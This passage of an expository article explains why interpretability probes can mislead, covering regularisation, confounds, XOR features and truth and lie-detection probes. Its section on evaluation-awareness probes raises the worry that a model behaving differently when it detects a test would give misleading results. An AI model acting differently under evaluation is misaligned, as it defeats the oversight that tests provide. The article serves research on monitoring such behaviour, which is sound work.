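If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If Y is a number and V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it is the share of variance explained (R²) multiplied by the variance of Y.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encryption. Given unlimited computing power, an encrypted message and its plain text determine each other, so they hold the same mutual information about any other variable. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although the data-processing inequality means it can't create mutual information.

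For the two small Othello networks, the usable information in bits is as follows.

| Activation holds | Colour, linear probe | Ownership, linear probe | Colour, any probe | Ownership, any probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ownership and turn (M, P) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| colour and turn (C, P) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Linear probes distinguish the two networks, but unrestricted probes don't. Similarly, adding the extra unit u from earlier to the activation (M, P) raises the linearly usable information about colour from zero to one bit, although u is computed from M and P and so adds no mutual information. Larger networks can also have this gap between total and usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a variable but low usable information if it encodes the variable in a highly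 nonlinear form.

The answer now depends on the choice of V, which has to come from outside the data. The usual argument for linear probes is that later layers start by taking weighted sums of the activation, so the rest of the network can readily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study but point out that it is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, because a single hidden layer with enough units can represent practically any function. No restriction on V helps when two variables differ only in the names of their labels, since any family of probes that can predict one set of labels can predict the renamed set equally well.

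### Identifiability

Statisticians call the general problem non-identifiability. Each setting of a statistical model's parameters implies a probability distribution for the data. The model is identifiable if different settings always imply different distributions. If two settings imply the same distribution, statisticians call them observationally equivalent, and we couldn't tell them apart even with an infinite sample.

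Researchers use a probe to find out which variable the activations encode, and their data are activations paired with labels. A candidate variable is identifiable when those data would look different if any other candidate were the right one. Whether it is identifiable depends on the kind of evidence. In the four-row example, the overall accuracy of unrestricted probes at predicting colour doesn't show whether the network encodes colour or ownership. Linear probes for both variables do show this, provided the network stores the two on separate axes.

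*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) extends this idea to explanations of networks in general. Its experiments used networks trained on simple Boolean functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several subnetworks could reproduce the same behaviour, one subnetwork could have several interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network even under causal tests. The result doesn't show how often this happens in large networks, but it does show that a successful explanation need not be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats non-identifiability as a root cause of many failures in the field, and recommends reporting the whole set of equivalent explanations instead of an arbitrary one. For a probe on odd Othello moves, that would mean reporting "black or mine".

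Mathematicians can prove that some things are identifiable, but the proofs come with conditions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden concepts that take a finite number of values. They show that a language model trained to predict the next word should end up with activations of approximately the form

f(x) = A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

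where x is the text so far, A is a fixed table of weights and b a fixed offset. The list in brackets has one entry for each combination of concept values, giving the log of its probability. The conditions include a sufficiently varied set of output words and text that nearly determines the concepts behind it.

The theorem doesn't settle the Othello question, because it recovers the concepts only up to the linear transformation A. If the concepts are ownership and turn, one entry in the list is "mine, White to move". If they are colour and turn, the same entry is "white, White to move". The two lists differ only in the names and order of their entries, and A can account for the reordering, so the theorem holds equally well for either description.

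*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that when two concepts always vary together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. It adds that, in theory, a couple of examples in which the concepts don't vary together can be enough to separate them.

Suppose the activation is a × u + b × v, where a and b are two variables equal to +1 or −1, and u and v are unknown directions. If a always equals b, the data contain only u + v and its negative, so you can't tell how much of the sum belongs to each variable. One example with a = +1 and b = −1 gives you u − v. Adding this to u + v and halving gives u, and subtracting it from u + v and halving gives v. If the network encodes only a, v comes out as zero. One example where the variables differ is therefore enough to separate their contributions, as long as the contributions simply add, there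 is no noise, the labels are right and the network treats the unusual example like the others.

In practice, a probe may need more than a few examples that break the tie. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often one pair of concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained linear probes on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely each probe's output tracked the true concept. The probes' performance held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. Even at a correlation of 0.9, a training set of that size should still contain thousands of sentences that break the tie, so the probes were not making full use of the examples available.

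## What a probe settles on when the data leave the choice open

When several probes fit the training data about equally well, as can happen with the correlated concepts that Mueller and colleagues studied, which one the fitting procedure produces depends partly on how strongly the activations vary with each variable. It also depends on settings that researchers often leave at their defaults, such as the penalty on large weights.

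Suppose two numbers in the activation, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training example, and a linear probe needs weights on them that sum to 1. The weights could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 30 and −29. All three probes make identical predictions on the training data and on held-out data from the same source. Their predictions differ only when x₁ and x₂ do. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the three probes output 1, −1 and 59.

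This can happen even without exact copies, whenever the activation has more numbers than there are training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, each probe for a visual concept was trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and had far more than 100 weights. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe for a yes/no label, separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Once a probe gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction matters. That direction depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, while Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, ended up with clearly different weights.

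### Sharing the weight or keeping one feature

Researchers usually limit the weights by adding a penalty to the loss. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Linear regression with an L2 penalty is called ridge regression.

For the two identical numbers above, the squared weights add up to 1 if one number gets all the weight and to 0.5 if each gets half, so the L2 penalty splits the weight evenly. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1 for every split in which neither weight is negative, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor any of these splits, and the result depends on the details of the software.

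Real features are rarely identical. For example, two features and a target might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99 between the features and a covariance with the target of 0.81 for the first feature and 0.80 for the second. The probe minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty, which is 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂|) for L1 and 0.05 × (w₁² + w₂²) for L2.

| Penalty | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Correlation of prediction with target |
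|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| L1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.81 |

All three probes predict equally well, but the L1 probe puts weight only on feature 1. If the covariances had been 0.80 and 0.81, it would have put weight only on feature 2. With 200 training examples, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.01 between the two covariances, so a new sample can easily reverse the L1 probe's choice. The L2 probe would put weight on both features each time, which is more stable, but neither probe shows which feature the network uses.

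Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found this pattern in a language model. An earlier paper had used an L1 probe to find a tiny set of neurons that it claimed signal when a model is making up an answer. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. The probes kept 4 to 10 neurons per set, 22 in all, and 19 of these had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had dropped. When they refitted with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, these included at most a quarter of the L1 choices, and none of them for one set of questions.

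The L1 probes still detected wrong answers, very well on biomedical questions and only modestly on general web questions. Switching off the chosen neurons also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. So the neurons carry a signal and have some effect on accuracy, but the probe doesn't show that only these neurons carry it. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether switching off the correlated neurons the probe had not chosen would have the same effect, and it might.

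### The weight on each direction

For regression probes, which predict a number instead of a category, you can work out the effect of the L2 penalty exactly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses this derivation to explain why a probe can read a variable almost perfectly from directions that the network doesn't use.

We first subtract the averages from the activations and the target, then rotate the axes of activation space so that coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated across the data. These new axes are the principal components. The activations vary a lot along some of them and little along others.

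Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one axis, fⱼ the target for that example, and n the number of examples. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the cross terms between axes vanish from the total squared error, and each axis has its own small problem. Its weight w minimises

Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope with respect to w is 2Σⱼ zⱼ(w zⱼ − fⱼ) + 2λw. Setting this to zero, solving for w and dividing top and bottom by n gives

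w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

With no penalty, the weight is cov/σ², where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σ² is the variance along the axis.

The problem starts with axes unrelated to the target, because their covariance with it in a finite sample is almost never exactly zero. Its typical size is σ × σ_f / √n, where σ is the standard deviation along the axis and σ_f is that of the target. Dividing by σ² gives a typical weight of σ_f / (σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

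Suppose you train a probe on 10,000 examples to predict a target with standard deviation 1. A high-variance axis has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. A low-variance axis has a standard deviation of 0.001 and no real relation to the target. Its chance covariance with the target is about 0.00001 and its variance is 0.000001, so its weight is about 10. The probe's weight vector therefore points within three degrees of the low-variance axis. The predictions are barely worse, because that axis adds only about 0.01 to a typical prediction. But if you treat the weight vector as the variable's direction and move the activation along it, nearly all of the movement is along the low-variance axis.

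A penalty of λ = 100 adds 0.01 to the variance along each axis. This reduces the weight on the high-variance axis from 0.5 to 0.495 and the weight on the low-variance axis from 10 to about 0.001.

When λ is very large, the denominators become nearly equal and the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. A high-variance axis that is unrelated to the target therefore still gets almost no weight, so a larger penalty doesn't simply favour high-variance axes. In this limit, the weights resemble the covariances that Haufe and colleagues used in place of a classifier's weights.

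### Reading a variable without being able to change it

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on two networks. In each, they compared an unpenalised probe, ridge probes with a range of penalties, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from the outcomes of interventions instead of from labels.

The first network is a small transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers per activation, that an earlier team had trained on sequences from an artificial random process. The process moves between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. For someone who sees only the symbols, the probabilities of the three hidden states, called the belief state, contain everything from the past that helps predict the next symbol. Emneby and colleagues ran every possible sequence of one to eight symbols through the network,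 9,840 in all, and weighted each by its probability. They fitted probes for the belief state, edited activations so that a probe would read a chosen belief, and checked whether the network's prediction for the next symbol changed to match.

The second network is Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The probes predicted a named person's birth year from the activation at the end of the name in layer 8, for 8,000 prompts. The prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. To test a direction, the team took the component along it from one person's activation, put it into another's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade moved towards the first person's.

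In the table, probe loss is the mean squared error in predicting the variable, and intervention loss is the mean squared error between the output after the edit and the output the edit should have produced. The ridge rows use the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss. DAS is not fitted to labels, so its probe loss comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards.

| Network | Direction from | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
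|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small transformer | unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| small transformer | ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

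In both networks, the unpenalised probe reads the variable best, but editing along its direction changes the output least. Its intervention loss on Llama is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reads the variable worse, but editing along its direction works nearly as well as editing along the DAS direction.

An unpenalised probe spreads its weight over many axes, and a combination of them might matter even if no single one does. Emneby and colleagues tested for this by using DAS to search for an effective direction in the space spanned by the 100 axes that carried the most weight in the unpenalised Llama probe, and found none.

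Testing on held-out data would have caught the bad probe on Llama but not on the small transformer. On Llama, with a fifth of the data held out, the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the small transformer, the unpenalised probe was more than ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, so a researcher choosing the penalty by accuracy would have used none, even though editing along the unpenalised probe's direction had virtually no effect.

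Sampling noise also doesn't explain that case, because the data contain every sequence. The low-variance directions must have some real covariance with the belief state, but the network doesn't use that covariance. One axis, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5 per cent of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues don't settle its source.

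Results from Llama count against the objection that ridge probes succeed only because they favour high-variance directions, which the network happens to use. The highest-variance axis in Llama has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the best ridge direction, which has little weight on that axis. The best penalty there, λ = 10,000, adds 1.25 to each variance, which damps axes with variances far below 1.25 and leaves those well above it nearly unchanged.

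The study covers only one language model, and its theory is about regression, whereas most probes are classifiers. Even the best directions only halve the intervention loss on Llama. The team picked each penalty using the same intervention loss it reports, but with only about a dozen penalties to choose from, this can't have made the result look much better. More importantly, the proof shows that unpenalised probes are prone to fail, but not that ridge probes find the direction the network uses. Without intervention data, you wouldn't know which penalty to pick.

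### When the rival is loud

A penalty keeps a probe from relying on directions in which the activations vary little, but not from relying on a rival variable that affects the activations as strongly as the intended one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a worst case, in which a linear classifier was trained on activations of the language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels perfectly.

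The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier's answer matched the profession in 61.9 per cent of biographies and the gender in 87.4 per cent. Half of the biographies were agreement cases, like those in training, so these figures imply that the classifier got about 99 per cent of the agreement cases right. On the disagreement cases, the female professors and male nurses, its answer matched the gender about three times out of four.

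Here is a simple model of how that can happen. Suppose the activation holds gender g and profession p, each +1 or −1, along two perpendicular directions with strengths s_g and s_p. In training g always equals p. An L2-penalised probe, or one that gradient descent trains from zero weights, then weights each direction in proportion to its strength, and its score is proportional to

s_g² × g + s_p² × p

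When g and p disagree, the sign of the score follows the stronger variable. The probe's scores in these cases therefore show which variable affects the activations more, regardless of what the researcher calls the probe. Gender may well be stronger in biographies, where pronouns repeat it in sentence after sentence, but Marks and colleagues did not measure this.

The activations already contained the information about profession. To use it without new labels, Marks and colleagues broke the activations into components with a sparse autoencoder and found 67 that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They read the texts that most strongly activated each component, judged 55 of the components irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, and its accuracy on gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. After further training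 on the same confounded biographies, it reached 93.1 per cent on profession, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. The original training data didn't determine whether the classifier should use profession or gender, so people made that choice by judging what each component meant. This only works if people can interpret the components, and the team could interpret almost none when they tried the method with single neurons.

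Probes pick up confounds even in ordinary image collections, where nobody has arranged them. *Probing the Probes* first trained a standard horse probe on activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. It then collected 50 images without horses that this probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and trained a second probe to tell them from other images without horses. On average, the second probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the first's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

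Some of this overlap comes from the design. The second probe was trained on images that the first probe scored highly, so it partly learned to copy the first, including its mistakes. The 0.62 therefore doesn't measure how much of a standard probe is spurious.

Other evidence in the study doesn't have this problem. On average, only 16 per cent of the positive evidence that standard probes used came from inside the object's outline. Probes for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and those for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a sign of open sky. When the study pasted the objects onto random backgrounds, the accuracy of standard probes fell from 82.9 to 55.1 per cent, barely better than chance. Pasting also makes images unnatural in other ways, which may explain part of the fall.

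Probes trained to respond where the object is, using its outline as a label, dropped much less, from 63.3 to 59.0 per cent. They started lower because they could not use the surroundings.

The study also tried probes that subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Apart from scale, this difference is the covariance with a yes/no label, so it points in the same direction as a probe with a very large L2 penalty. The accuracy of these probes fell from 80.4 to 53.5 per cent and, unlike that of standard probes, did not improve with more training data. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, one horse on a beach hardly changes the average. A heavier penalty would therefore make a probe rely less on directions in which activations vary little, but it would also make the probe slower to learn from the few examples in which the correlated features don't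 occur together.

### Correlated concepts and their side effects

In the biographies, gender and profession were perfectly correlated. Mueller and colleagues could control how strongly two concept values were correlated by repeating sentences that had both. Of their four concepts, voice and tense had two values each, sentiment had three, and subject area had four.

One study compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, which are trained without labels. For each concept value, it took the autoencoder component that tracked the value best and measured how strongly the two correlated. The probes got worse once the correlation between the confounded concepts passed 0.5, but they did better than the autoencoders until it reached about 0.9. So if you know which concept you are looking for, labels help even when they are confounded.

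One kind of autoencoder kept its score even when the variables were perfectly correlated. It trains on the differences between the activations of two sentences rather than on single activations, and theory predicts that this should identify the concepts. It scored lower than the probes over most of the range of correlations, but its result shows again that outside assumptions can separate concepts that the labels can't.

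By the usual measures, the autoencoders had separated the concepts. Most components responded to just one concept, although a typical concept was spread over about ten components. Mueller and colleagues then checked whether changing a component would change only its own concept. They set the best component for a concept to five times its highest natural value, ran the rest of the network, and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts had changed.

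The target value changed as expected, but so did values of the other three concepts. Selectivity is the effect on the target value divided by the combined effect on all those other values. Its average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and both models. There are seven to nine other values, so each moved very roughly half as much as the target at a score of 0.25, and roughly a seventh as much at 0.84. Some components scored much higher than average, so a few concepts were nearly separate.

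These side effects were about as common when the concepts were almost independent in the training sentences as when their correlation was 0.9, so correlation in the data can't be the main cause. The components also don't interfere with each other, because changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The side effects may occur because the components that respond to a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

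The test has some weaknesses. Steering at five times the highest natural value may push the network into states it never reaches by itself. The team steered only with autoencoder components, so the result doesn't show how selective probe directions would be. The sentences, with just four concepts, are also much simpler than ordinary text. Still, finding that a component cleanly tracks one concept isn't enough to conclude that it controls only that concept.

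### Combinations that coincide with a feature

In each case so far, the variables that fit the probe's data equally well were ones someone had thought to name. An older post by Sam Marks, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, raises the possibility that combinations nobody would think of also fit the data.

The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. A linear probe on the activations of layer 14 could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word not" was true, though the model has no obvious reason to track this. The probe needs a separate direction for this combination, because with the two basic features alone it could classify at most three of the four cases correctly. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the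 two basic features but got no more than about 75 per cent on the combination, so the trained weights matter.

The evidence for a general rule is mixed. Each probe had 5,120 weights but only about 2,400 training statements, and the small data set produced some strange scores below 50 per cent elsewhere in the experiments. A rerun with 10,000 inputs of another kind was meant to check that larger data sets avoid such scores. A commenter who tried a similar test on a different model got over 90 per cent on the basic features but at most 75 on the combination. Another commenter described one way a probe could find such combinations by accident, which is by picking up slight differences in how the model computes one feature when the other is present.

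If a model does hold such combinations, they matter for any probe trained on data in which some feature never changes. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let their XOR, the product a × b, have its own direction. Suppose you want a probe for a, and b is +1 in all of your training data. Then a × b equals a in every example, and the probe gives weight to both directions, in proportion to their strengths s_a and s_ab. Its score is proportional to

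s_a² × a + s_ab² × (a × b)

On new data where b is −1, the second term changes sign. If the two directions are equally strong, the terms cancel and the probe does no better than chance, even though b is unrelated to a and nothing in the training data revealed the problem. If the combination is half as strong as the basic feature, the score keeps its sign but shrinks by 40 per cent, from 1.25 to 0.75 in units of s_a².

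Probes often do carry over to new data, so the combinations are probably weaker than the basic features. The activations in the post fit this. The presence of "not" and of "Alice" showed up along the first and third principal components, while their combination appeared only from about the sixth. A probe for whether a statement is true, trained on the Alice statements, worked fine on the Bob statements. One trained on statements without "not" carried over much less well to statements with it, which is a concern for anyone training a lie detector on one style of sentence.

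When two features a and b are always equal in training, their product is constant and a penalised probe gives it no weight. But any third feature c that stays constant in training gives two more variables, a × c and b × c, that match the labels as well as a and b do. There are then four variables that fit equally well instead of two, and each further constant feature adds two more. Examples where a and b differ would separate a from b, but separating a from a × c also requires examples where c varies.

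The same arithmetic applies to Nanda's odd-move probe for Othello. Colour and ownership coincide on odd moves, so a probe trained on them would have mixed the two if the network had represented both equally strongly. On even moves, where the correspondence reverses, the two parts would have cancelled, and the probe would have told black discs from white no better than chance. Instead, its answers on even moves were fairly accurate once swapped, so the ownership signal at the layer Nanda probed must have been clearly stronger than any linear signal for colour.

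## Test data in which the candidate variables disagree

Nanda identified the variable that the odd-move probe was detecting by testing it on even moves, where "black" and "mine" label different discs. You can test any probe this way if you can find or make inputs on which the candidate variables disagree, and if you write down beforehand the score you expect for each candidate. Since 2023, researchers have tested lie-detection probes for language models this way and have repeatedly found that the probes were detecting some variable other than truth.

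### Building a two-by-two test

Safety researchers want to know whether a language model can tell when someone is testing it, because a model that behaves differently in tests gives misleading results. Some have trained linear probes to separate benchmark questions, which come from standard test sets, from messages people type to chatbots. These probes score close to 100 per cent. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and chat messages don't, so a probe that detected only the layout would score just as well.

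The first step is to list everything that correlates with the label in the training data. Here the list includes layout, length, tone and the collection each prompt came from. Software can help. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training texts without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns yes or no for any text. Their program then counts how often each pattern occurs with each label and keeps the associations that also hold in held-out data. In a large set of sentence pairs, for example, the odds that one sentence contradicts the other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. The program was built for text classifiers, but the same method could list candidate variables for a probe. An association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, though. Of ten patterns the program kept for the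 sentence-pair task, one language model depended on nine and another on six.

The next step is to cross the intended variable with a rival. Two yes/no variables give four cells, two where the variables agree and two where they disagree. For each cell, the experimenter writes down the answer the probe would give if it read the intended variable and the answer it would give if it read the rival. Ordinary data fill the agreement cells but may leave the disagreement cells nearly empty, so the experimenter has to search for examples or make them.

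Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The tests with a benchmark layout came from three benchmarks, and the ordinary prompts with a casual layout came from a public collection of chatbot conversations. To make ordinary prompts that look like tests, Devbunova had another language model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, without mentioning a test. The tests that look casual were opening lines from a benchmark of conversational reasoning. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on the two agreement cells, after matching the lengths of their prompts, and trained a second probe on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts in each cell that a probe classed as tests.

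| Purpose | Layout | Prediction if the probe reads purpose | Prediction if it reads layout | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test | benchmark | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| test | casual | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ordinary use | casual | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ordinary use | benchmark | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe follows the layout almost exactly. Its accuracy averaged over the four cells is 51 per cent, and reporting only that average would make it look like guessing. Devbunova also rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic tone while leaving their layout alone. The standard probe classed almost none of the rewritten messages as tests, so it wasn't responding to tone.

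Artificial examples can introduce unintended clues. The model that rewrote the chat messages sometimes filled in an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classed only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests; afterwards, it classed 94 or 95 per cent that way.

The second probe is harder to interpret. Every ordinary prompt, rewritten or not, came from the same collection of chats, and every test prompt came from somewhere else. The probe may have learned to recognise the collection, and held-out prompts from the same sources can't show whether it did. The labels are also debatable. A bare question with four lettered options probably is a test, and a model could sensibly infer this from the layout, but the design counts that answer as wrong. Devbunova acknowledges that some cells rely on stand-ins, but still concludes that the second probe learned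 the purpose of a prompt. The results better support the narrower claim that the standard method can't separate purpose from layout.

Larger models may depend less on layout. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six fairly small models whether each prompt was a test and why. In the models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90 per cent of the stated reasons. In those with about 12 billion, they made up about 60 per cent, and about 35 per cent were inferences about the prompt's purpose or memories of a known benchmark. But a model's stated reasons may differ from what its activations encode, and the study doesn't vary layout and purpose independently.

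*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for layout in the training data instead. Its probe is trained on 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, and differ only in whether their wording suggests a test or ordinary use. A probe trained this way can't rely on layout, but it could still respond to explicit mentions of a benchmark.

### Other ways to arrange the disagreement

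You learn the most from test data that includes all four combinations of the two variables, but other designs are common. A probe that follows the rival variable produces a different result in each design.

A balanced test set has equal numbers of examples in each of the four cells, and the results are often reported as a single score. A probe that follows the rival variable scores 50 per cent, the same as a probe that has learned nothing. To tell them apart, you also have to score the probe's answers against the rival variable's labels, as Marks and colleagues did when they checked their profession classifier against gender.

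In a reversed test set, the two variables disagree in every case. A probe that follows the rival variable therefore scores close to zero, well below what guessing would give. But without agreement cases, you can't tell from a middling score whether the probe mixes the two variables or fails on this sort of text altogether.

If you suspect that a probe depends on something in its training data but can't name it, you can hold out a whole group of examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this for lies. It trains probes on replies that a model gave after being told to deceive, counting a wrong answer as a lie only if the model otherwise gets the statement right. It also scores each probe on other types of lie. A drop in score would show that the probe had learned something specific to the first type, but not what it was.

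If a rival variable agrees with the intended one in one set of data and is its opposite in another, you can also predict that a probe tracking the rival will flip its answers between the two, as with the odd and even Othello moves. A probe's accuracy can fall for many reasons, but few of them would make it give the opposite answer every time.

### Scores that drop part of the way

Accuracy on the disagreement cases often falls between the two predictions. One reason is that the probe uses both variables. Suppose its score is 0.6 times the intended variable plus 0.4 times the rival, each counted as +1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the variables agree, the score is on average two standard deviations from the cut-off, and the probe is right 98 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the average distance is only 0.4 standard deviations, and the probe is right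 66 per cent of the time. The probe uses the same mixture every time, so this result does not mean that it reads the intended variable in two-thirds of cases and the rival in the rest.

The best cut-off may also have moved. If a new kind of prompt adds 2 to every score, a probe that gave +1 to true statements and −1 to false ones now gives +3 and +1, and classifies every statement as true. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent although it still separates the two groups perfectly. Researchers avoid this problem by reporting the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

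The probe may also do poorly because the new examples are unusual and produce activations unlike any in its training data. You can check this with equally unusual examples in which the variables agree. If the probe does well on those, unusualness isn't the cause. Finally, the labels may be wrong, or the network's activations may not encode the answers, and in either case no probe could do well.

### Truth, negation and likelihood

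Probes for truth usually train on simple statements that people have labelled true or false. In early 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained nonlinear probes on such statements and tested them on topics left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for the language model LLaMA-30B. When scientific facts were the held-out topic, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

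Levinstein and Herrmann then tested on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy on negated scientific facts was 37 to 41 per cent, and it rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent when they added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Testing on held-out topics had not exposed the problem, because almost all the statements about every topic were affirmative.

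*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examines another variable that could explain such a reversal, the probability of the text. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B, a language model, assigns to the text is 0.85. For translations of Spanish words, it is 0.95. When "not" is added to the statements, the correlations become −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most probable is still France.

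Marks and Tegmark tested whether probability could explain their truth probes' results by training other probes to detect only probability. They used 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely continuation. The resulting probes classified the Spanish translations well but did worse than chance on data where probable statements tend to be false. Probes trained on comparisons such as "x is larger than y" and their opposites classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. So the larger models hold some information about truth beyond how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes generally generalized better to other data when they were trained on statements and their opposites.

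A model by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, shows why affirmative statements aren't enough. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic. The direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. The product τp is +1 whenever the statement links two things that belong together, as both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" do. It is another example of a product of two features that has its own direction.

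If you train a probe on affirmative statements only, p is always +1, so the probe picks up both directions. On negated statements, the t_P part changes sign. If t_P is stronger than t_G, the probe classifies true negated statements as false. Levinstein and Herrmann saw this kind of reversal, although they used nonlinear probes on a different model.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from affirmative and negated statements together and tested them on held-out topics. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false for both kinds of statement, with an AUROC of 0.98 in one comparison. The AUROC for t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

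Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an attempt to find truth without labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, so that the two get confident probabilities that add up to one. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on LLaMA-30B, the probes were 50 to 57 per cent accurate. The last-layer probe gave unnegated statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

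Many variables satisfy the consistency rule. For any property, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a statement is true and has the property and the probability that it isn't both add up to one. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes as easily as "true". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves the stronger result that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS training rule equally well. In one of its experiments, the text included a character with an implied opinion, and the unsupervised probes sometimes learned to predict that opinion instead of the truth.

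### Four rivals for truth

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception against four rival variables that tend to accompany truth.

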